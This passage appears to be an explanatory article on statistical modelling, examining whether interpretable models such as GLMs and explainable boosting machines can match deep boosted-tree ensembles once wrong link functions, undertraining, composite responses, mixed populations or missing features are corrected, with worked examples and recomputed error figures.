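# Whether interpretable models can match opaque ones once wrong model assumptions are corrected

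## Models, misspecification and interpretability

A predictive model is a rule that estimates something unknown about a case (the outcome) from known facts about it (the features). Lenders use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. Some models are short enough for a person to check every step by hand. Others consist of thousands of numbers whose joint effect nobody can follow, and these opaque models often predict better on data arranged in tables. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether a more carefully built readable model could do as well.

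Pricing a used car makes a small example. Panton, Leech and Aitchison (2023), in *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification*, offer this equation, in dollars, as a model that anyone can read:

$$\text{price} = 3000 - 1000\cdot\text{diesel} + 50\cdot\text{red} + 100\cdot\text{economy} - 450\cdot\text{years}$$

In the equation, "diesel", "red" and "economy" each equal 1 if the description fits the car and 0 if it does not. For a two-year-old red diesel the equation gives 3000 − 1000 + 50 − 900, or 1,150 dollars, and the reader can see where each part of the price came from. Panton and colleagues contrast this equation with a model made of a hundred small decision trees, which is typical of models built with the software library XGBoost. They draw two of the trees and point out that showing the full model would require drawing the other 98.

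Suppose the hundred trees are more accurate than the formula on cars that neither model has seen. Car prices may follow rules too complicated for any short formula, or the formula may contain a mistake that someone could correct without making it longer. This illustrative formula does contain a mistake. It subtracts 450 dollars for every year of age, so a seven-year-old plain petrol car has a predicted price of minus 150 dollars. A formula that subtracted a percentage each year would be just as short and would never predict a price below zero.

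Statisticians call this kind of mistake misspecification. It occurs when the model cannot express the true relationship or assumes the wrong kind of data. Panton and colleagues argue that part of the advantage of opaque tree models comes from compensating for such mistakes.

### Four families of models

The least flexible family here is the generalized linear model (GLM). Nelder and Wedderburn (1972), in *Generalized linear models*, brought models for several kinds of outcome, among them counts and yes/no results, under a single fitting procedure. The formula is

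$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

where $E[y]$ is the expected outcome for a case with features $x_1, \dots, x_p$, the weights $\beta$ come from the data, and $g$ is the link function, which the modeller picks beforehand. The link sets the scale on which the model adds effects. If $g$ leaves its input unchanged (the identity link), the formula is ordinary linear regression, like the car equation. If $g$ is the logarithm, adding on the log scale means multiplying on the original one, and each feature raises or lowers the outcome by a percentage.

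A GLM assumes that each feature has a linear effect on the chosen scale and that this effect does not depend on the other features. It also assumes that the data follow a particular distribution around the expected value, such as the Poisson for counts. According to the documentation for SAS's statistics software, the link applies to the mean of the data, not to the data themselves. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of prices is therefore different from fitting a GLM with a log link, and converting the line's predictions back into dollars can introduce bias.

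Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, dropped the straight lines. A generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve learned from the data. A car could lose value fast for three years and slowly afterwards, and a reader would see this in the graph for age. What remains is the assumption that effects add up on the scale of $g$.

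The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern GAM that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as free software in *InterpretML*. Training builds the curves from many small trees. It cycles through the features one at a time and changes each curve only slightly on each pass, so the order of the features does not matter. It can then detect pairs of features that need a joint term and add a function $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for each. To make a prediction, the model looks up the value of each term, adds the values and converts the total back from the link scale. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) write a more general formula with terms for sets of two or more features, and note that such terms often make the model harder to interpret.

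A decision tree works without sums. It is a branching series of yes/no questions ("Is the car older than four years?"), and each path through the questions ends in a leaf that holds one number. In the notation of Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper that introduced that library, a tree is

$$f(x) = w_{q(x)}$$

where $q(x)$ is the leaf that case $x$ reaches and $w$ is the list of numbers in the leaves. The tree assumes that the outcome is constant within each leaf. It needs no link and no additivity, though a steady slope costs it one leaf per step.

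Boosted trees bring the sum back:

$$\hat{y} = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_K(x)$$

Each $f_k$ is a tree, and $K$ commonly runs from a hundred to a few thousand. Training adds the trees one by one, choosing each to reduce the error that the earlier ones left. It also shrinks each new tree by a constant factor, which leaves room for later trees to improve the result. The main setting besides $K$ is the depth $d$, the largest number of questions on any path. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (Ki and Guntuboyina, 2026) gives XGBoost's default depth as six, while Panton and colleagues give it as three and draw their trees at that depth.

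This order from rigid to flexible is only rough. A small tree can express a joint effect of two features that a plain GAM cannot, but only the GAM can express a smooth curve.

### Link functions and interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Panton and colleagues use a made-up price list for gemstones to show how much interaction depends on the choice of scale.

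| Price in dollars | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 300 |
| Blue | 200 | 600 |

Someone who adds effects in dollars starts from 100 for a small red stone, adds 100 for blue and 200 for large, and arrives at 400 for a large blue stone. The list price is 600. The formula needs a fourth number, an interaction term of 200 dollars for stones that are both blue and large. Someone who multiplies starts from 100, doubles it for blue and triples it for large, and arrives at 600 directly. On the log scale the formula is

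$$\log(\text{price}) = \log 100 + \log 2\cdot\text{blue} + \log 3\cdot\text{large}$$

with three numbers and no interaction. Both formulas reproduce the list exactly, so the question of whether colour and size interact has no answer until someone names the scale.

Two features do not interact on the scale $g$ if $g(E[y])$ equals a function of one plus a function of the other. Jia and colleagues apply the same idea to larger sets, whose features interact if $g(E[y])$ cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of the features.

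The gemstones are one example of a general pattern. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two risk factors multiply each other's effects, their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. A simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) generates a thousand outcomes whose logarithm is the sum of two features and random noise. Regressing the logarithm on the features gives an interaction of −0.018, smaller in magnitude than its standard error of 0.031, but regressing the raw outcome on the same features gives a statistically significant interaction.

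Taking logarithms can create an interaction rather than remove one. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7 and heavy asbestos exposure alone by 10.2. If there were no interaction on the log scale, these effects would multiply, and people with both exposures would have about 221 times the baseline risk. They had 43 times, and the difference from the 31 expected if the effects added was not statistically significant.

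Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some change of scale eliminates it. Not all interactions are removable. In another study they cite, a type of hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight (1.54 times the risk of women who had never used it) and a lower risk among obese women (0.67 times). Changing the scale cannot turn an increase into a decrease, so such a reversal is an interaction on every scale. Without a reversal, whether there is an interaction depends on the scale.

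A tree of depth one, or stump, splits on a single feature, so a sum of stumps is a GAM with steps in place of smooth curves, and it has no interactions on its link scale. A path with two splits can single out stones that are both blue and large. In general, a sum of trees of depth $d$ contains no interaction among more than $d$ features. Ki and Guntuboyina prove this by rewriting every tree as a sum of products, with one factor for each threshold on a path. Panton and colleagues show that when all features are yes/no, boosted trees of depth $d$ with enough training make the same predictions as a GLM that includes every interaction of up to $d$ features. They checked this on four such features, using the first sixteen prime numbers as outcomes, and the two models gave identical results at every depth below four.

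Fitting the gemstone list therefore requires trees of depth two with an identity link, but only stumps with a log link. If deeper trees predict better, the reason may be a real interaction or just a badly chosen link.

### Where prediction error comes from

A model can be wrong for several reasons, and correcting its assumptions helps with only some of them. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, set out the standard accounting. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on new cases. Let $y^*$ be the best prediction that anyone could make from the recorded features, $f^*$ the best model in the chosen family, and $\hat{f}$ the family member that fits the available data best. Then

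$$R(\hat{f}) = \underbrace{R(y^*)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{R(f^*) - R(y^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{f}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Noise is the variation in price between cars with identical features. No model of those features can remove it, though recording another feature might. Approximation error arises because the model family cannot express the true relationship, and estimation error arises because there is too little data to find the family's best member. Brown and Ali also give a formula with a fourth term, optimisation error, for training that stops short of the best fit, for example when someone adds too few trees.

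Misspecification is mainly a form of approximation error. In the gemstone example, if the four types of stone are equally common, the best additive formula without an interaction term prices the red stones at 50 and 350 dollars and the blue ones at 250 and 550, so every price is off by 50 dollars. The list contains no noise, and a million more stones would not reduce the error, because no formula of this kind can do better on average. A wrong assumption about the scatter of outcomes does harm differently, by changing how much weight the fit gives each case and therefore which model in the family it selects.

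Enlarging the family of models can lower approximation error and cannot raise it, because the larger family contains every model in the smaller one. But it usually raises estimation error, because more candidates fit the sample by chance, and a fixed amount of data is not enough to distinguish them from the good ones. With ten yes/no features, for example, a GLM without interactions has eleven parameters to estimate, while a GLM with every possible interaction has 1,024, one for each combination of features. Each combination may occur in only a handful of cases.

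A better link function avoids this trade-off. The log-link formula for the gemstones has three parameters, the same number as the additive formula that fails, but its approximation error is zero because its model family contains the true relationship. If opaque models are more accurate mostly because they compensate for such errors, correcting the errors directly could bring the same gain without the extra data that flexible models need.

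*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) uses the same split between approximation and estimation error to describe the effect of requiring interpretability. It treats the requirement as restricting the learner to the models in a large family that people judge interpretable, such as trees below a certain size. The best model in a subset cannot beat the best model in the whole family, so approximation error stays the same or rises. Estimation error may fall by more, so total error can rise or fall. The inequality for approximation error holds only when the interpretable models are a subset of the opaque ones. A log-link GLM does not belong to the family of stump sums with an identity link, and on the gemstones it beats every member of that family.

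Brown and Ali show that bias and variance differ from approximation and estimation error. Bias measures how far the average prediction, over many possible training sets, lies from the best one, and an average of models can fall outside the model family. For example, averaging two stumps with steps at different places gives a function with two steps, which no single stump can express. Zero bias therefore does not prove that a model's assumptions are right. In Brown and Ali's experiment on synthetic data, the bias of a regression tree fell to zero beyond depth six, although even the best tree of that depth still had approximation error.

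### Two senses of interpretability

"Interpretable" has no agreed definition. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that follows field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. They define a "black box" as a formula that is either too complicated for any human to follow or kept secret by its owner. Only the complicated kind is relevant to accuracy, since a secret formula may be very short.

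In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes senses of "interpretability" that others conflate. A model is simulatable if a person can take the features of a case and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns how well people understand the training procedure. Simulatability is stricter than decomposability because, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is always decomposable as well.

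The car equation passes both tests. An EBM with thirty features passes only decomposability, since a person can study each of its thirty graphs but can hardly keep them all in mind at once. A model made of a hundred trees of depth three, with up to 800 leaves in total, fails both. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks sixteen interpretable methods, likewise classes linear models, GLMs and EBMs as decomposable. It classes decision trees as simulatable if a depth limit keeps them small (at most six levels in its tests).

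Lipton denies that any family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of features or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability also has a weakness, because the weight on a feature depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also records old age, infancy and weak immunity.

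Trees appear on both sides of the comparison. Large ensembles of deep trees are the opaque models that may be compensating for wrong assumptions. A single small tree, like a GLM or GAM, is an interpretable model that could replace them. Whether a small tree can match the ensembles' accuracy is a separate question with its own evidence.

### What it means to match an opaque model

Three measures of error recur in the research.

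- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in the units of the outcome.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so that large misses count for more.
- AUC, for yes/no outcomes, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Saying that an interpretable model "matches" an opaque one can mean several things. In the strictest sense, the two models have equal error. In a looser sense, their errors differ by no more than chance variation in the test sample would produce. In the loosest sense, the difference is real but too small to change any decision people make with the model.

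In a comparison by Nori and colleagues, the interpretable EBM matched XGBoost on one dataset and scored higher on another, though the second result is less certain. On records of 7,043 telephone customers, some of whom cancelled their contracts, the EBM had an AUC of 0.851 and XGBoost 0.850. Logistic regression, the usual GLM for yes/no outcomes, had 0.804. On records of 303 heart patients, the EBM had 0.916 and XGBoost 0.870, but with so few patients, a different division into training and test data could shift either figure by several hundredths. All the models also ran on default settings, which can distort the comparison. On a set of credit card transactions, LightGBM had 0.685 and XGBoost 0.981. Both are libraries for boosted trees, so the gap reflects their settings more than the method.

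Whether a loss in performance is small enough to ignore depends on the use, and a summary figure can be misleading. Rudin and colleagues describe a medical example in which a reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases. Obvious cases can also make two models look alike, since both rank them correctly. If a lender has many easy applications, a simple model and an opaque one may have nearly the same AUC but disagree about the borderline applicants, whose loans depend on which model the lender uses.

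## The view that opaque models win by making up for wrong assumptions

Panton and colleagues begin with a puzzle about tree depth. Ensembles of trees ten questions deep are common and often win contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The usual explanation is that deep trees capture interactions. If so, a model that needs trees of depth ten has found joint effects of up to ten features, but few datasets are large enough to estimate such effects.

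The doubt rests on a rule of thumb derived in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023). Suppose that half of $N$ people receive a treatment, and that women and men are equally common in both halves. The main effect is a difference between two averages of $N/2$ people each. Its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of individual outcomes. The interaction is the treatment's effect on women minus its effect on men. It combines four averages of $N/4$ people each, so its standard error is $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction equally well takes $4^2 = 16$ times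 as many people.

If each feature added to an interaction doubles the standard error and halves the effect, a three-way interaction needs 256 times as much data as a main effect, and a ten-way interaction needs $16^9$, or about 69 billion, times as much.

The puzzle is real, but the factor of 16 makes it look stronger than it is. Gelman notes that the factor does not in general apply to regularized estimates, which pull effects towards zero, and boosting regularizes by shrinking every tree. The factor also falls from 16 to 1 if the interaction is twice the size of the main effect. A tree's depth is also only an upper limit on how many features can interact. A path of ten questions may use six of them on a car's age, to trace a curve, and involve just three features in all. Even so, deep trees raise estimation error, so they should lose to shallow ones if there is little joint structure.

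Friedman (2001), who invented gradient boosting, argued in *Greedy Function Approximation* that the best tree size depends mainly on the highest order of the important interactions, and that large trees would probably never be necessary. He tested tree sizes on 100 randomly generated functions of ten features. On average, the error of stumps was 23.2% above that of the best tree size for each function. The figure was 2.4% for trees with six leaves, 2.2% for 11 leaves and 3.7% for 21 leaves, so going beyond six leaves barely helped. Panton and colleagues mistake these numbers of leaves for depths when they describe the experiments as using depths of 11 and 21. A balanced tree with 11 leaves has a depth of only four.

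If interactions do not explain the popular tree depths, something else about the data or the training must. The explanation is unlikely to be that real systems are structured like trees. The notebook entry *(Decision, Classification, Regression, Prediction) Trees in Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024) notes that trees can approximate almost anything, but its author cannot think of any system for which a tree is a well-specified model.

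The answer that Panton and colleagues give first appeared in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*. Depth, on this view, compensates for mistakes elsewhere in the model. The paper draws four conclusions:

1. Problems other than interactions may be present where people use tree models, and may account for part of the advantage of deep trees over shallow ones.
2. The gap between tree ensembles and the best interpretable model may be smaller than an ordinary search over model settings suggests.
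3. The depth that trees need for their best accuracy may also be smaller than such a search suggests.
4. Interpretable models might match some of the models that seem to need depth, once someone corrects the problems.

The essay calls its version of this list "intentionally weak". Its evidence comes from artificial datasets with known rules, where deep trees predict better than stumps even though the rules contain no ordinary interactions. One such dataset is enough to show that the effect can happen, but no artificial dataset can prove the essay's first statement, that these problems occur in at least some real datasets. The essay also speculates that the same is true of neural networks, and that stumps plus a few readable interactions could match much more complex models.

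### Too little training

The simplest scenario has no wrong assumption about the data. Each of a thousand simulated rows has the results of ten fair coin flips as its features, and the outcome is the number of heads plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each head adds exactly one to the expected outcome, so a sum of stumps with an identity link can express the rule perfectly. Yet with 100 trees, Panton and colleagues report an MAE of 1.967 for depth one, 1.916 for depth two and 1.886 for depth three.

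The essay explains this in a dialogue with an irritated imaginary reader, who has found in the code that the learning rate, the factor that shrinks each new tree, is set to 0.01. Each tree therefore corrects only 1% of the error it could.

A short calculation reproduces the reported results. Versions of XGBoost from that period started from a prediction of 0.5 for every row, while the average outcome here is 5. After 100 corrections of 1%, a fraction $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of that initial error remains, and the predictions are still about 1.65 too low on average. The effects of the coins are also far from learned. A stump corrects one coin at a time, so 100 stumps correct each coin about ten times, while 100 trees of depth three correct each coin about thirty times. For depth $d$ this gives

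$$\text{RMSE}^2 \approx (4.5\cdot 0.99^{100})^2 + 2.5\cdot 0.99^{20d} + 1$$

The first term is the error in the average, the second is the variation between rows that the trees have not yet learned, and the third is the noise. The formula predicts RMSEs of 2.40, 2.32 and 2.25 for depths one to three, and the reported values are 2.38, 2.30 and 2.25. Increasing the depth acts here like raising the learning rate. All three models also do worse than always predicting 5, which has an RMSE of about 1.87.

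The advantage disappears when the learning rate is high enough, as these MAEs from Panton and colleagues show.

| Learning rate | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0948 | 0.9323 | 0.8541 |
| 0.1 | 0.9053 | 0.8289 | 0.8164 |
| 0.2 | 0.7994 | 0.8124 | 0.8166 |
| 0.4 | 0.7883 | 0.8130 | 0.8250 |
| Best of six rates | 0.7883 | 0.8099 | 0.8164 |

Because of the noise, no model can achieve an MAE below $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, on average. Well-trained stumps reach that floor (and can score slightly below it on a particular test sample), while the deeper trees begin to fit noise. But someone who fixed the learning rate at 0.1 and varied only the depth would choose depth three and might conclude that the coins interact. A fair comparison of depths requires tuning the other settings separately for each depth.

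Panton and colleagues concede that the mistake can also favour shallow trees, because overtraining makes them look better than they should. They give two reasons to expect a bias towards depth anyway. Undertrained models tend to be worse than overtrained ones, and deep trees can represent both simple and joint effects, while stumps can represent only simple ones.

Poor tuning is common enough for this to matter. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) compared ways of choosing the settings of boosted trees on 59 datasets. Default settings and small search grids often produced very inaccurate models, and accurate tuning typically took more than 100 trials.

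Undertraining cannot fully explain deep trees, though. In *Tunability*, Probst, Bischl and Boulesteix (2018) looked for the XGBoost settings that worked best on average across 38 classification datasets. The best settings combined a depth of 13 with 4,168 trees and a learning rate of 0.018, which is a lot of training. Tuning depth alone, starting from the default of six, raised the AUC by only about 0.001 on average. That figure compares deep trees with other fairly deep trees, so it doesn't show how much accuracy stumps would lose.

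### Wrong links and composite responses

The gemstone prices show the effect of a wrong link function. Fitting them takes trees of depth two on the dollar scale but only depth one on the log scale. Real outcomes usually mix additive and multiplicative effects, in which case no standard link is exactly right. Panton and colleagues recommend using the least incorrect one, which should at least reduce the tree depth needed.

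Wrong assumptions are harder to correct when the response combines several different quantities. Suppose a zoo wants to predict how many injuries each lion inflicts on the staff in a year. Bites, scratches and headbutts may depend on the lion's features in different ways, but the zoo has recorded only the total. An insurer that cannot separate honest claims from fraudulent ones has the same problem.

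The artificial version uses four coins and three hidden components. In every component, each coin either doubles or halves the expected count. Heads on the first coin doubles all three components. Heads on the second coin doubles component A and halves the other two, heads on the third doubles only B, and heads on the fourth doubles only C. Tails always does the opposite of heads. With $s_i = 1$ for heads and $s_i = -1$ for tails, the expected total is

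$$E[y\mid x] = 2^{s_1+s_2-s_3-s_4} + 2^{s_1-s_2+s_3-s_4} + 2^{s_1-s_2-s_3+s_4}$$

The outcome is a Poisson count with this mean. Each of the three terms is a product with one factor per coin, so a log-link model without interactions could describe any one term perfectly, but not their sum. The table compares the expected total when the first coin shows heads with the values from the best-fitting model without interactions.

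| Heads among the other three coins | Expected outcome | Best product of single-coin factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 8.25 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

When the other two of these coins show tails, turning the second coin to heads raises the expected outcome from 12 to 18. When one of them already shows heads, the same change lowers it from 18 to 8.25. A product model can't fit both changes because it gives the second coin a single factor, which would have to be above 1 for the first change and below 1 for the second. The best compromise is a factor of two-thirds per head, which is badly wrong for rows where all three coins show tails.

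Stumps with a log link have this limitation. Panton and colleagues report an MAE of 2.94 for 100 stumps and 1.96 for 100 trees of depth three. Undertraining does not explain the gap, because 200 stumps also have an MAE of 2.94. The RMSEs are close to those implied by the generator. The product model in the table should have an RMSE of about 4.07, and a model that predicted the expected outcome exactly should have about 2.71 because of the Poisson noise. In two runs, stumps had RMSEs of 4.04 and 4.10, while the depth-three trees had 2.64 and 2.72. Depth three therefore removed nearly all of the avoidable error.

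If the coins added to each component instead of multiplying it, depth would not help, because a sum of additive formulas is itself additive. Human height, another of the essay's examples, is the sum of leg, torso and head lengths. Whether a model of height needs depth depends on whether features such as sex and age change those lengths by fixed amounts or by percentages.

This scenario also best explains the puzzle about sample size. Gelman's factor of 16 assumes that interactions are small, but a composite response can make them large. On the log scale, the average effect of the second coin is −0.54, and its interaction with the third is −0.71. By the same arithmetic, estimating an interaction of this relative size takes only two or three times as much data as estimating the main effect. A larger version of the experiment, with eight coins, needs quite deep trees. The MAE falls from 11.67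 with stumps to 4.17 at depth two, 3.14 at depth three, 2.81 at depth four and 2.77 at depth five, and then stays flat. Panton and colleagues say it levels off because only six of the eight coins act differently in different components. Three short multiplicative formulas generated the data, which would be hard to guess from these results alone.

### Mixed populations

In a composite response, several processes contribute to the same row. In a mixed population, each row follows one process, but the data doesn't show which one. For example, the zoo's injury records might cover lions and tigers without a column for the species.

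The generator assigns a quarter of the rows to group A and the rest to group B, then discards the label. It flips twelve coins per row. In both groups, each head among flips 1–3 doubles the expected count and each head among flips 10–12 halves it. Each head among flips 4–6 doubles the count in group A but halves it in group B, and flips 7–9 do the reverse. Let $a$, $u$, $v$ and $b$ be the numbers of heads in flips 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. A model that cannot see the group has to predict the average over both:

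$$E[y\mid x] = 2^{a-b}\left(\tfrac14\cdot 2^{u-v} + \tfrac34\cdot 2^{v-u}\right)$$

The formula is a pure product within each group, but the bracket is not. As $u-v$ goes from −3 to 3, the bracket takes the values 6.03, 3.06, 1.63, 1.00, 0.88, 1.19 and 2.09. An extra head among flips 4–6 therefore lowers the expected outcome in most rows but raises it where $u-v$ is already 1 or more.

Stumps can learn the downward trend but miss the upturn. This adds little error because $u-v$ exceeds 1 in only about one row in nine. Panton and colleagues report an MAE of 1.166 for stumps, with either 1,000 or 2,000 trees, and 1.143 for trees of depth three, a difference of 2%.

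Those figures cannot come from the generator as printed. The matching RMSEs are 1.74 and 1.70, but the formula implies that even a model predicting $E[y\mid x]$ exactly would have an RMSE of about 2.46. The runs probably used a milder version of the generator. A second table in the paper fits the formula, with an MAE of 1.463 for stumps and 1.418 for depth three, and RMSEs of 2.63 and 2.47. The best model without interactions should have an RMSE of about 2.63, and depth three again comes close to the limit of 2.46. The conclusion still holds, with an improvement in MAE of about 3%.

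Even the best possible model without a species column has a high error. About two-thirds of its squared error comes from not knowing the group, and the rest is Poisson noise. Depth recovers the average over the two groups, but the zoo would need a species column to know which group an animal belongs to. Adding that column would reduce the error much more than depth does.

### Missing features

The last scenario removes features that are correlated with the ones that remain. Each of six binary features doubles the expected count when it equals 1, but the model receives only three of them. Panton and colleagues report an MAE of 7.41 for stumps and 7.04 for trees of depth three. Doubling the number of stumps again brought no improvement.

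The formula in the paper does not produce this effect. It starts with six independent fair coins and reverses each recorded result with probability 0.1. The reversed results are still independent and fair, so the three visible results carry no information about the three hidden ones. The hidden results therefore multiply every prediction by the same average factor, $1.5^3 = 3.375$, and the expected outcome for $n$ visible heads is $3.375\cdot 2^n$, which stumps with a log link can express exactly.

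The essay describes a different generator, with one coin per row. The row contains six noisy copies of that single result, each reversed with a probability of one in ten. The visible copies now say a good deal about the hidden ones. If the coin shows heads, each hidden copy multiplies the expected count by $0.9\cdot 2 + 0.1\cdot 1 = 1.9$ on average, and the three together multiply it by $1.9^3 = 6.859$. If it shows tails, the average factor is 1.1 per copy and $1.1^3 = 1.331$ for all three. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin shows heads, given $n$ heads among the visible copies, is

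$$p_n = \frac{0.9^n\,0.1^{3-n}}{0.9^n\,0.1^{3-n} + 0.1^n\,0.9^{3-n}}$$

This is about 0.001, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.999 for zero to three visible heads. The expected outcome is the product of the visible factor and the average hidden factor:

$$E[y\mid n] = 2^n\left(6.859\,p_n + 1.331\,(1-p_n)\right)$$

| Visible heads | One shared coin | Six independent coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 3.77 | 6.75 |
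| 2 | 25.2 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 54.8 | 27 |

With independent coins, every head doubles the outcome. With a shared coin, the first head multiplies it by 2.8, the second by 6.7 and the third by 2.2. The second head has the largest effect because it changes which side the evidence about the hidden features favors, from tails to heads. Stumps have to use one factor per feature, but a tree of depth three can hold a separate value for every combination of the three features.

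The reported errors also suggest that the experiment used the shared coin. With a shared coin, a model with the correct expected outcomes should have an RMSE of about 11.2, and the trees of depth three had 11.1. With six independent coins, the RMSE would be about 8.8. The paper's formula therefore appears to be a write-up error, and the experiment otherwise supports the claim.

As in the mixed population, depth helps a model use the recorded features as well as possible but does not supply the missing ones. Panton and colleagues advise modellers to look for extra features, and they point out that adding a column, even one that correlates strongly with existing columns, can make the best model simpler. If all six copies were recorded, a log-link formula with seven numbers would be exactly right.

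### Two scenarios that failed

Panton and colleagues also describe two problems that deeper trees did not help with. One was a strongly curved effect, such as a W-shaped relation between a continuous feature and the outcome. Shallow and deep trees learned the parts of the W in a different order, but deep trees had no reliable advantage in any version of the experiment. A sum of stumps can approximate any curve in a single feature, so the extra depth was not needed to represent the W.

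The other failure involved outliers, or more generally a wrong assumption about how outcomes scatter around their mean. With severe enough outliers, trees of depth ten had a consistently lower MAE than trees of depth five, but they were never consistently better than stumps. Extra depth did not systematically improve RMSE. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* includes these failures partly to avoid publication bias.

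In the experiments, depth compensated for only some of the wrong assumptions. Leaving undertraining aside, it helped only where the mistake changed how the features combine.

### Interactions under another name

The essay's imaginary reader objects to that pattern with "Semantics!" The reader argues that deep trees would have no advantage over shallow ones if the coins did not alter one another's effects on the total. If the reader is right, the composite, mixed and missing-feature scenarios contain interactions after all, and the usual explanation of why depth helps is correct.

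The objection is right about the recorded features. With adequate training and plentiful data, stumps will find the best model that has no interactions on the scale of the chosen link. If deeper trees still predict better, the features must interact on that scale.

On yes/no features, well-trained boosted trees are equivalent to GLMs with interactions, which also supports this view. Panton and colleagues fitted the matching GLM alongside each boosted model in the composite, mixed and missing-feature scenarios. The two performed almost alike every time, and the GLM with three-way interactions always beat the GLM with none. They use this to rule out badly chosen training settings as an explanation for their results, because an unpenalized GLM has a single best fit and no learning rate to get wrong. The comparison also shows that the deep trees' contribution in these experiments was interaction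 terms. For continuous features, a depth-two boosted model can similarly be rewritten as a GAM with pairwise interactions by collecting its leaves, as the software documentation page *XGBoost Depth 2* explains.

Changing the scale would not remove all of these interactions either. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if a change of scale can eliminate it. The gemstone interaction is removable, and in principle so is the missing-feature interaction, because the expected outcome rises with every visible head, and a specially made link could space the four values evenly. In the composite and mixed scenarios, the same coin raises the expected outcome in some rows and lowers it in others, so those interactions are not removable.

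The essay accepts most of this. It agrees that analysing these systems as interactions gives the right predictions, but claims that they can also be described more briefly in their own terms, as a sum or a mixture of simple processes. Under that description, no individual process contains interactions, even though the total does.

Whether the composite description is shorter depends on the size of the problem. A composite model with $S$ components and $B$ yes/no features needs $S(B+1)$ coefficients, while a GLM with every possible interaction needs $2^B$. For the four coins, this is 15 against 16. Panton and colleagues acknowledge that the GLM with three-way interactions, which was enough here, also has 15, so the composite model is no shorter. The interaction description can be shorter still. The first coin multiplies the total by four whatever the others show, so it needs only one coefficient,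 and a GLM with all interactions among the other three coins has nine coefficients in total.

With eight coins, the composite model has 27 coefficients and the GLM with all interactions has 256. This somewhat overstates the composite model's advantage, because two of the coins act alike in all components and need no interaction terms. Without those terms, the GLM has 66 coefficients, which is still far more than 27. The gap grows quickly, since each extra coin that acts differently in different components adds three coefficients to the composite model and doubles the number of values the GLM must estimate. The reply is therefore weak for the example in the paper's main text but strong for larger problems of the same kind.

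A genuine interaction can also be modelled as a composite response, the reverse of a composite response passing for an interaction. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* ends with an example, a larger gemstone list that has a genuine interaction on the log scale. Colour and size multiply the price as before, but a big green stone costs $2,700 where the separate factors predict $900. A composite model can reproduce this by adding a second component to the ordinary price. That component starts at $1800\varepsilon^2$ dollars, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number, and is multiplied by $1/\varepsilon$ if the stone is green and again if it is big. It comes to exactly $1,800 for a big green stone and practically zero for every other stone. The essay does not recommend the method, because any regularization would ruin such extreme coefficients.

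This is why predictive accuracy alone cannot decide between the two descriptions. If both give the same expected outcome for every combination of features, they make identical predictions and have identical errors on any test set. With limited data, the shorter description may predict better because it has fewer coefficients to estimate. That advantage shrinks as the sample grows, and it shows only that one formula needed fewer coefficients to approximate the same outcomes.

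Other evidence can sometimes separate them. In the mixed population, the outcomes vary more around their mean than a single Poisson process would allow, because the two groups have different means. A model that treats the data as one Poisson population with interactions can get every average right and still underestimate this variation. This test doesn't work for the composite response, because a sum of independent Poisson counts is itself a Poisson count. The total has the same distribution whether three simple processes produced it or one process with interactions. To distinguish these two cases, the zoo would have to record bites and scratches separately, or change something that affects only one type of injury, such as giving the staff thicker gloves.

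The choice of description matters for the accuracy of interpretable models because it suggests what a modeller should try. Someone who sees interactions will add interaction terms, which soon become too numerous for a person to read. Someone who suspects a composite response or a mixed population will look for a few simple formulas instead. Those formulas are certain to exist for the artificial datasets but not for real ones. In an online summary of the paper by Panton and colleagues, Leech concedes that their linear repairs "did not work that well" on randomly selected real data.

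## The view that an accurate simple model usually exists

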